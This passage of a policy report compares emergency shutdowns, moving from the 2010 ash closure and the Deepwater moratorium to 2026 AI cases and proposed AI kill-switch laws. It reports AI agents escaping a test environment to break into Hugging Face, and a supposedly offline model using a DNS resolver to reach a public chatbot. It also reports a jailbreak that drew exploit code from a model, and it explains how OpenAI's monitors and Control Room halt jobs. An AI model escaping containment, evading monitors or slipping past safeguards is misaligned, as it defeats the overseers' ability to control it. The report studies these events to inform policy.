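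At 5:30 p.m. on 20 April, the CAA's board met and accepted 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air as safe, provided that airlines inspected their engines between flights. Nine manufacturers publicly backed the limit, and British airspace reopened at 10 p.m. AIN's *Volcanic Ash Cloud Paralyzes Swath European Airspace* (2010) reported that Britain appeared to have given way under intense commercial and political pressure, but it also mentioned the new technical evidence and a forecast change in the wind. All three probably contributed, and the record does not show which mattered most.

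Measurements suggest that much of the closure was excessive. According to DW's *Ash cloud aftermath*, test flights by research aircraft found no more than 100 micrograms of ash per cubic metre, a twentieth of the concentration that manufacturers thought would damage an engine. A year later, *Ten megatons of ash and three megatons of sulphur dioxide* (2011), from DLR, the German aerospace centre whose aircraft took many of the measurements, reported that concentrations over Germany had never exceeded the new limit. If regulators had adopted that limit before the eruption, Germany would probably not have needed to close its airspace.

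The evidence for Britain, which is closer to Iceland, is less clear. On 17 April an aircraft operator in Cornwall found ash on an airframe after landing. When the plume returned in early May, concentrations exceeded the new limit, and airports closed in Scotland and Northern Ireland. So the danger was real in some places, and regulators could still close airspace under the new limit where necessary.

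The cost test also counts against a six-day closure. Airlines lost about $300 million a day. If a crash would have cost $2 billion and the closure was sure to prevent it, each day of closure was worthwhile only if the chance of a crash that day was above 15 per cent. Counting the cost to stranded passengers would raise that threshold. On 15 April, with no agreed limit for ash and no measurements, an official could reasonably have feared a risk above 15 per cent. By 19 April, measurements had made a risk that high hard to believe. The more serious mistake came earlier, when regulators and manufacturers left the safe concentration undecided for years because nobody was losing money over it.

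In December 2010 the International Civil Aviation Organization, which had issued the old guidance, finished revising its European plan so that it recognised three levels of ash, according to ReliefWeb. When another Icelandic volcano, Grímsvötn, erupted in May 2011, airlines could fly through denser ash if they had first shown the regulator how they would do it safely. The disruption lasted only a few days, but the ash also affected a smaller area.

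### The drilling moratorium, 2010

On 20 April 2010, the day British airspace reopened, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil poured from the well for months. President Obama gave his interior secretary, Ken Salazar, 30 days to recommend safety measures. On 28 May Salazar suspended the drilling of new deepwater wells for six months.

A federal statute gave him that power by allowing the Interior Department to suspend offshore operations that threaten serious, irreparable or immediate harm. The order also resembled a change freeze, since wells that were already producing could continue. But the companies that supplied and serviced drilling rigs earned much of their money from new wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which owned supply vessels, sued on 7 June, and other companies soon joined it. Together, the plaintiffs employed more than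 11,875 people.

Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June. He accepted that drilling might need new safety rules but found that the government had not explained why every rig had to stop (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, *Order and Reasons*, 2010). The moratorium covered 33 permitted rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion. Its supporting report discussed drilling in water deeper than 1,000 feet, but the moratorium applied to depths over 500 feet. Salazar had not considered suspending rigs individually until each met the new safety requirements.

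The government had also damaged its own case. Its report implied that seven experts from the National Academy of Engineering had reviewed the recommendations. Five of them and three other experts said publicly that they opposed a blanket moratorium, and that officials had added it after the experts' final review. The draft they had seen contained a narrower moratorium.

There was a respectable argument for stopping every rig, since all of them relied on similar equipment as a last defence against a blowout, an uncontrolled release of oil and gas. In one study the government submitted, the blades meant to cut through the drill pipe and seal the well failed on three of the six rigs tested. Officials also doubted that they could respond to a second spill while the first continued. Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf* quotes an environmental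 lawyer who used Feldman's analogy to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that after a jumbo jet crash it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators found the cause. Nine years later, the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after a second crash. After a single failure, regulators may not know whether others share the fault, and they have to decide how long to let the others keep operating while they find out.

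A rough calculation suggests that Feldman's alternative was easier to justify than the six-month moratorium, even for someone who took the danger seriously. Suppose each of the 33 rigs lost $500,000 for every idle day. The moratorium would then cost about $3 billion. The Deepwater Horizon disaster eventually cost BP, which was drilling the well, more than $60 billion. Even if the moratorium was sure to prevent another such disaster, the chance of one within six months had to be above 5 per cent to make it worthwhile, which seems high given how rare such disasters had been. If inspectors could have cleared each rig within a month, the cost would have fallen to about $500 million and the threshold to less than 1 per cent.

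On 8 July an appeals court refused to reinstate the moratorium because the government had not shown that it would probably suffer irreparable harm during the appeal (Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Servs. v. Salazar* (2010)). Four days later Salazar withdrew his order and issued another to much the same effect. His lawyers argued in a filing (Justia's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar et al*) that this was a new decision with its own evidence. Feldman disagreed and held the department in contempt in February 2011 (Environmental Law Reporter's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, LLC v. Salazar* (2011)). The appeals court reversed him in 2013 because his injunction had applied only to the first order.

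The government therefore kept its power to stop drilling, and the companies' court victory did not put the rigs back to work. In a related case, *Order & Reasons* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2011) describes two successive bans over five months. The court granted an injunction to a drilling company that was still waiting for permits after the bans.

Some rigs had left for other countries by then, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. Perez cites a law review article that put the losses at roughly 60,000 jobs on the Gulf Coast and found that deepwater permits had fallen by about 71 per cent. The job figure is probably too high for the moratorium alone. It equals 40 per cent of the 150,000 jobs that Feldman linked directly to all offshore operations, most of which continued, and the spill itself put many people out of work. But a rig contracted elsewhere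 does not come back when a moratorium expires, so a six-month stop could cost much more than six months of lost business.

### Why these shutdowns were harder to order or sustain

There is little direct evidence in these cases that fear of blame made officials hesitate. It may also push them towards a shutdown, since Salazar would have faced far harsher criticism for a second blowout than for idle rigs. Officials are usually safest from blame when they follow the existing rule. British controllers had a rule to avoid all ash, so they closed the airspace within a day. The FAA waited for data, as was its practice. Someone who wants an official to act quickly in an emergency should therefore worry less about the official's courage than about what the written procedure requires when the facts are unclear.

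Disputed evidence did more damage. The evidence was in plain view in Texas in 2021, when everyone in the control room could read the grid's frequency, and on 11 September 2001, when it was on television. In the other cases, much of the evidence belonged to companies with money at stake. Boeing held the test results on MCAS, and engine manufacturers knew most about how much ash their engines could survive. The experts who reviewed the drilling report did not work for the companies suing, but the government lost their support by misdescribing their views. That gave the companies a stronger argument than their own losses did.

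The first drilling ban stayed in force for only 25 days even though it had an end date, while the 737 MAX grounding lasted 20 months without one, so a date was evidently not enough to sustain a shutdown. Boeing could bring the restart closer by completing a list of fixes, but a drilling company with a safe rig could do nothing to shorten its suspension. During the ash closure, airlines at first had neither a date nor a condition they could meet, and they tried to change the rule.

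Companies are likely to challenge a shutdown when the losses fall on a few organised firms, but this also depends on what they need from the regulator. Boeing could not sell an aircraft that passengers feared, so it needed the FAA's approval more than a quick restart. The airlines in 2010 had passengers waiting to fly, and Hornbeck's customers were oil companies that wanted to drill. Neither the airlines nor Hornbeck needed the shutdown to win back customers, and both had good reason to want it to end immediately.

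## AI models withdrawn or paused so far

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Anthropic thought the order was a mistake, but it withdrew both models from everyone the same day. Between July and October OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, twice stopped work on its most advanced models without being ordered to.

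### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, which could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Mythos 5 had few safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber-defence. Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that check for dangerous requests and block them.

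Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards. Their prompts got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the Treasury secretary and other officials about the jailbreak.

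The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter directed the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Perez cites a news report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so Americans lost access to both models too. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

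The models came back in stages. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations. *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado's critique of how the government handled the case, estimates that there were roughly 100 of them. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

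### The legal basis

The government has never published the order or named the law behind it. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an analysis in the law and policy journal Just Security, concludes that the order was most likely issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China.

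This gave the department standing authority it could use in an afternoon, but nobody had designed it for withdrawing a consumer product. Earlier letters dealt with specific buyers, while this one covered every foreigner in the world and a product previously free of export restrictions, which is why Just Security calls its breadth unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American export control on a particular frontier model. Export law can apply to people inside the United States because it can treat giving a foreign employee access to controlled technology as an export.

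President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI ten days earlier. As Perez points out, the order did not specify who could halt a deployed model, and it stated that it created no licensing requirement for new ones. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so no court has decided whether a power concerned with weapons of mass destruction covers a program that finds software flaws.

Export law was also poorly suited to the danger. The order would have barred a British hospital's security team from using Fable 5 while leaving an American criminal free to use the jailbreak. It covered Mythos 5 too, although the jailbreak posed no new risk there, because Mythos 5 had few safeguards to bypass and was open only to vetted users.

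### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, said the White House had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and that Amodei had declined. By his account, the order was a last resort. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specifics, that officials had supplied only verbal evidence, and that the jailbreak was narrow. It had seen a demonstration in which Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak.

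Anthropic later tested this claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models identified the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but anyone with access to the other models could try to repeat its tests.

The government has published much less, so part of its case has to be inferred. The jailbreak may have mattered less for its output than for what it suggested about the safeguards, which were all that prevented the public from using Mythos 5's abilities. On 9 June Xander Davies, who leads a team at Britain's AI Security Institute that tries to break safeguards, said his team had also built a jailbreak within hours that drew malicious answers to single questions. After two more days, the team could sometimes get Fable 5 to carry out several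 malicious steps in a row. Davies called this substantial progress towards a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of dangerous behaviour. It is unclear whether American officials relied on this work, but someone who had read it could reasonably have doubted that the safeguards would last.

The disagreement is about *e*, the share of the harm that a stop averts. Suppose a million people used Fable 5 for work and going back to an older model cost each of them $10 a working day. The withdrawal lasted 12 working days, so it would have cost $120 million. If criminals with Fable 5 might have done $5 billion of damage and the withdrawal would have prevented half of it, the break-even probability was about 5 per cent. But if they could have done nearly all of that damage with other models, and the withdrawal would have prevented only a fiftieth of it, the break-even probability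 was 120 per cent, so no evidence of danger could have justified the withdrawal.

On the public evidence, a stop of a few days while experts checked the safeguards would have been defensible. A stop of nearly three weeks is harder to defend, because Anthropic relied on comparing the model with others, which takes hours or days.

Anthropic objected to the process as well as the evidence. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only under a statute and through a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if officials treated every narrow jailbreak as grounds for a recall, no company could release a new model. Maldonado thought the government should have disclosed the flaw confidentially, given the company a fixed time to repair it and escalated only if the repair failed. If Sacks's account is right, the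 government had already made something like that confidential disclosure, and Anthropic had refused to repair the flaw.

To get Fable 5 restored, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, which made the model slightly less useful. Anthropic also promised the government expanded access to new models before release, dedicated staff and computing power for joint research. The government has not said which of these measures satisfied it, so another company in the same position would not know what to offer.

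### What users lost

No published study seems to have measured how much the withdrawal harmed users. The British MP Tom Tugendhat said that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight, some in the middle of vital research. A European Commission spokesperson objected that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to look for software that called the models indirectly, and to check their contracts and data rules before switching to another model.

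The losses were probably modest for most people. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations can have come to depend on it, and users could go back to the model they had used the week before. A withdrawal after a year of use would be much more disruptive. The longer-term harm may be greater if foreign buyers now expect Washington to cut them off again. French politicians used the episode to argue for relying on European companies such as Mistral.

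On 31 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced an immediate temporary ban on OpenAI's processing of Italian users' data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages, and it cited a recent data breach. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy. Matteo Salvini, the deputy prime minister, called the regulator's decision disproportionate, but the Garante is independent and the block stayed in place for four weeks.

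In April the Garante listed what OpenAI had to change. The company explained more clearly how it used data, gave people a way to object to their data being used for training, and added an age check. ChatGPT returned on 28 April.

The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky studied the ban's effect on programmers in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). They collected hourly records of coding output for more than 8,000 professionals in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italy's output with the change elsewhere to filter out anything that affected programmers everywhere. Italian output fell by about 50 per cent in the first two business days after the ban, then recovered.

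Output may have recovered because people found workarounds. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other countries and found a significant increase in Italians' searches for tools that get around blocks and in their use of Tor, which hides where a user is connecting from. A programmer whose output halved for two days lost the equivalent of one working day during the four-week block.

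The 50 per cent figure needs caution because the same economists reached a different result with more data. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) used daily records for more than 36,000 GitHub users. During the ban, less experienced Italian programmers briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began, and beginners may have been spending more time on it than it saved them. Together, the two papers suggest a short disruption that affected people differently, and they provide little evidence of a large average loss. Programmers in 2026 rely on AI for far more of their work, so neither result is much help in estimating how a ban would affect them now.

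Workarounds make a stop less disruptive but also less effective. While ChatGPT was blocked in Italy, people there could still use it by making their computers appear to be in France. Nobody could reach Fable 5 that way in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched it off everywhere. If the company had been able to block only foreigners, determined attackers would have been among the first to pose as Americans.

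### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI had paused a model before its best-known incident. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during staff trials in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company suspended access, added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited use.

In July 2026 OpenAI agents, AI models that take actions on their own, escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which also prompted legislation. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company immediately stopped running its frontier models on research jobs that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to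 release. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high score.) Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) dates the reinforcement learning pause to late July. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August.

Astra also raised concern because OpenAI thought the model might have critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company would slow the model's development, as its safety framework required, and had voluntarily told the White House about the delay.

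OpenAI also wrote a rule for future emergencies. If its monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Those teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like foreign regulators' response to the second 737 MAX crash, the rule makes stopping the default when there is doubt. The monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the activity it monitors, and OpenAI says it will not bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

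The new arrangements failed within five weeks. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline used a DNS resolver, a service that looks up the numerical address behind a website's name, to pass questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, the stop came about two hours late.

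OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, and all use of them with tools, from 20 September to 1 October, but announced the pause only on 25 September. ChatGPT and the service for outside developers kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. The article also reports that OpenAI abandoned the run in question and planned a new one with more safeguards, even though the old run's scoring already penalised escapes of this kind.

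The company would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and attacking its own system in further tests. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops. On 28 September, three days before work resumed, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a frontier reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. OpenAI called a full safety case, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration.

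### A halt within 35 seconds

In November OpenAI described a more reliable way to stop a job. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains a central system of that name, which tracks research jobs and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, sets out the steps:

1. A monitoring system sends Control Room the identification number of the job it wants to stop.
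2. The job keeps asking for inference, because a model produces its output through many separate requests.
3. At the next request, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
4. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses and the model can produce nothing more.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores earlier permissions instead of checking each one again. OpenAI is trying to remove the delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. An agent that disabled Control Room would therefore stop itself, but an ordinary fault would also interrupt much research.

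The 35 seconds start when a person decides to stop the job or a monitor triggers the stop. In September, the alert and its acknowledgement took up to 18 minutes, and Control Room would have shortened only the two and a half hours that followed. To make escapes less likely, OpenAI also now runs frontier training without live internet access, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*. A job stops automatically if monitors detect that its model has reached the internet, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

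Control Room covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, and the company is extending it to other research. It does not cover the models the public uses. OpenAI says those run on a more centralised system and that it has separate means of taking them down, but it has not given a comparable figure for how long that would take.

### Ordered and voluntary stops

| Stop | Authority | Evidence | Main cost | Terms of return |
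|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection law | Published objections | Italian users | Published list of changes |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Probably export law; order unpublished | Amazon's report, described verbally | All users, and Anthropic | Private negotiation |
| OpenAI, July–August 2026 | The company's own decision | Its investigation of the break-in | Delayed research | Each job had to meet new security rules |
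| OpenAI, September 2026 | The company's own decision | Its monitoring records | Delayed research | Gap closed and further tests passed |

Like the change freezes of 1999, OpenAI's pauses left existing users unaffected. The company also had its own records of what had gone wrong, so it did not have to persuade anyone else to hand over evidence, as the FAA had to persuade Boeing. But OpenAI both set the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. It was satisfied with its first set of improvements in August, but a model got past them in September.

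Italy's order had the clearest terms. Clear terms let a company start making the required changes and let outsiders check whether the regulator honours them. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic had to find out in private meetings what the Commerce Department would accept. It had a strong reason to settle quickly, because it had filed papers for a stock market flotation only days before the order and could not sell its newest models until the government allowed it.

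A government request can work much like an order. In late June OpenAI delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, though Perez records that it complied under protest. The request rested on voluntary testing agreements, so OpenAI could in principle have refused, but it had seen the government shut off a competitor's models two weeks earlier. OpenAI released the model on 9 July.

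Voluntary pauses also depend on what competitors do. The Next Web reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to slow down while OpenAI held back its largest run. Anthropic later found three cases in which its own models had escaped during outside security tests, and according to 北京商报 it then froze the configuration of some training environments and suspended non-essential training. A joint pause would remove the fear of falling behind, but it carries an antitrust risk that would have been familiar to companies in 1999. TechSpot reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit by backing Amodei's call to slow development.

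## Proposed and existing powers to shut down AI

When the US government forced Fable 5 offline in June 2026, it most likely relied on export law, because Congress had never passed a law for shutting down AI models. On 23 July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed one. British legislators were already trying to add a similar power to a cybersecurity bill. Since August, the European Commission has been able to order AI models off the European market. A 2025 Texas law lets utilities disconnect the data centres that run AI models, but only to protect the grid.

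### The AI Kill Switch Act

The American bill, H.R. 9917, *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), would cover a company that sells access to an AI system whose development took more than $100 million of computing power at cloud prices. The company and its affiliates must also have earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions every year. A company with no customers or revenue would fall outside the bill, even if it had trained a powerful model.

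Each covered company would have to be able to stop inference (running a trained model to produce outputs), end all user access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down.

The Secretary could order any of these steps, acting through the head of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. But the Secretary would first have to determine that a "covered incident" had occurred, meaning one of the following:

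- a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- a model behaves in a way its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
- a model hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for instance by changing its own safety restrictions.

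Three of these require no damage, so the Secretary could often act before anyone was hurt, but a warning would not be enough. The Fable 5 jailbreak would probably not have qualified, because people got round the safeguards, and the model had neither resisted its developer nor caused any known damage.

The bill might not have covered the Hugging Face break-in either, although its sponsors cited the incident when they announced the bill. (Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) notes that the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and eight days before OpenAI identified its own models as the source, so the bill was not written in response.) All four definitions exclude anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were in an internal cybersecurity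 evaluation. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left when they reached the open internet. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and an evaluation does not obviously stop being structured when it goes wrong. Congress could settle this by ending the exclusion as soon as a model reaches systems outside the test.

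The Secretary's order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy of such incident". Proportionality matters because a narrow measure can be worth taking on much weaker evidence. Suppose runaway agents might do $1 billion of damage. If shutting the model down for everyone would cost $50 million and prevent 90 per cent of the damage, it is worth doing when the probability of that damage is above about 5.6 per cent. If suspending the accounts that run such agents would cost $1 million and prevent 45 per cent, the threshold is about 0.2 per cent. An official could suspend the accounts on a suspicion and shut down the model only if the evidence grew stronger.

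A company that received an order would have to carry it out, preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and activity records, and warn users where practicable. The department would then audit or inspect the company to check that it had complied, and report to Congress.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order.

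Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. At the higher rate, the smallest covered company would owe a year's revenue after 25 days, but the fine might not deter the largest. A company that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its models takes in over $20 million a day, so it could lose less by paying the fine than by obeying. The bill also lets the Attorney General seek a court order, which would probably matter more to a company of that size.

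The slowest part of the process is alerting the Secretary to an incident. A company would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and until it did, the Secretary might not know there was anything to stop.

In August Lieu said on CNBC that Congress needed to pass the bill this year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). By early October Moran was still its only cosponsor, and the House had referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity (Perez). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

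### The British amendments

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed "last-resort powers" over data centres and AI in an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The campaign group ControlAI worked on it with him, according to its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment, including two Conservatives and a member of the Welsh party Plaid Cymru.

*Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (UK Parliament, 2026) would have let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State power to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. The Secretary of State would have needed reasonable grounds to believe that an important computer network had been compromised, that an AI system had contributed, and that the result posed a catastrophic risk. The amendment defined a catastrophic risk as a reasonable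 likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is narrower than the American one in most respects, since it would not cover a model that only hid something from its monitors. But it would have let the Secretary of State act on a reasonable belief, whereas the American bill requires a finding that an incident has occurred.

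The amendment dealt more fully than the American bill with whether a shutdown would work in an emergency. If ministers used the power, their regulations would have had to require data centres to install the necessary equipment, keep secure communication channels open to the government and hold regular emergency exercises. The Secretary of State would also have had to report to Parliament within seven days of any shutdown and try to arrange a debate in each House.

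MPs debated the bill on 16 June, four days after the American order against Fable 5. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reports that they voted on three amendments, and all three failed. Sobel's amendment was not among them, and the bill went to the House of Lords without it.

There, the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones revived the proposal with Beeban Kidron and Dido Harding. Their version appears in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a list of amendments dated 26 August. It extends the power from data centres to any AI system that a substantial number of people in Britain can use, and puts duties on the companies that provide the system as well as on the data centres' owners. It adds penalties of up to two years in prison for breaching those duties. A separate amendment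 from Clement-Jones would let the AI Security Institute set safety standards for advanced systems that could endanger essential services, and suspend systems that fail to meet them.

The Lords committee had apparently moved past the last-resort clause, which would follow Clause 29, by 4 September, when a later list from UK Parliament (2026) began at Clause 37. Committees of this type do not hold votes, so peers who want a vote must bring their amendment back at a later stage. TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reported that Sobel planned to introduce a separate AI Security Bill.

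### Powers already in force

The European Union's AI Act lets the Commission require the provider of a general-purpose AI model, such as the models behind ChatGPT, to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion would risk a fine of €600 million, as much as a month of fines at the highest American rate, ignoring the exchange rate.

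The Commission can use this power where it considers it "necessary and appropriate", a much looser test than the American or British one. But the power is designed for product regulation. The Commission may begin with a structured dialogue with the provider, and a model it removes from the European market could still run elsewhere. The Act also requires high-risk AI systems, such as some of those used in hiring, to have a stop button or something similar. The button is for the organisation using the system, and Perez notes that no public authority has the power to press it.

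In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can demand the emergency shutdown of an AI service to prevent imminent harm to life, and whoever receives the demand must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in an emergency, because so many officials share the power and no institution exists to carry it out. A Vietnamese law in force since March 2026 lets state agencies require a company to suspend or recall an AI system after a serious incident.

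The Texas law, Senate Bill 6, covers electricity users that can draw 75 MW or more, and many of the new ones are data centres. It does not address dangerous AI. Large users that connect to the grid after 2025 must have equipment that lets their utility disconnect them remotely during load shedding. The state's grid operator, ERCOT, can also tell large customers with backup generators to switch to them in an emergency. Disconnecting eight data centres drawing 75 MW each would have covered the 600 MW that New Orleans households and businesses went without in May 2025.

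Texas therefore has both the switches to cut power to data centres and a chain of command that has ordered real cuts. But the state could not lawfully use the switches on the grounds that a model was behaving dangerously. Using them might not stop the model anyway, because a data centre with generators can keep running without grid power. That ability to keep running also makes the law easier for data centre owners to accept.

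### How often anyone stops harmful AI

Perez searched forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI for requirements to stop a system, and found binding ones in only seven. Two are Chinese and two are Korean. The others are the EU's AI Act, Vietnam's law and a California law on labelling AI-generated content, which requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has disabled the labelling. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide for stopping a system while it is operating. Most of the others apply to a service, for instance by ordering a company to suspend it.

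California and New York require developers to report critical safety incidents, including a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, but neither state gives anyone the power to stop the model. The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying development or release. None of them commits the company to being able to stop a model that is already running. (OpenAI has since built such a control for its research jobs.)

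Perez also studied what happened when AI systems caused harm, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents using rules Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez then excluded 187 in which AI had played only an incidental part.

In 972 of the remaining 1,213 incidents, or about 80 per cent, nobody stopped the system. The other 241 stops break down as follows:

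| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company or another private institution withdrew it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| A technical cutoff in the system worked in real time | 32 |

The 80 per cent figure exaggerates how passive people were. Perez did not count withdrawals made after the harm was complete. For example, a security robot in a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but the incident still counts as one without a stop. The database also mostly records things that went wrong, so it will miss many cases where someone switched a system off in time.

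Perez judged that a stop would have been possible in 632 of the 972 incidents without one, but that legal authority was missing in 506 of these and technology in the other 126. This split is less reliable than the total, because the two models' judgements of feasibility matched in only about 60 per cent of incidents, and because Perez chose to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem although no technology can reliably screen them out.

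The pattern reverses for systems that act with little supervision, which are the ones most likely to need an emergency shutdown. The technology to stop them was missing in 30 of 35 cases. A law that only gave an official the power to issue orders would not fix this more common problem, so the American bill and the British amendments are right to also require companies to build the means of stopping. But 23 of those 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so they are weak evidence about a model running in a data centre.

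### Arguments about the powers

Supporters mostly cite the need for control and speed. Moran described the aim as "making sure humans keep the capability to control the technology we build", in a statement from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Clement-Jones called the British power a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

There is a good case for deciding in advance who has the authority to shut down AI. But the developer will usually be able to act sooner than any minister, because it sees the evidence first and controls the model. A government power is most useful when the developer does not want to stop or disagrees that there is a danger.

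That is also when people are most likely to suspect abuse. Under the American bill, a political appointee would decide whether an incident had occurred, choose the response and then rule on the company's request to reconsider. Non-public information that companies submitted would be exempt from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders could struggle to check the decision. A company could lose weeks of business before the court ruled.

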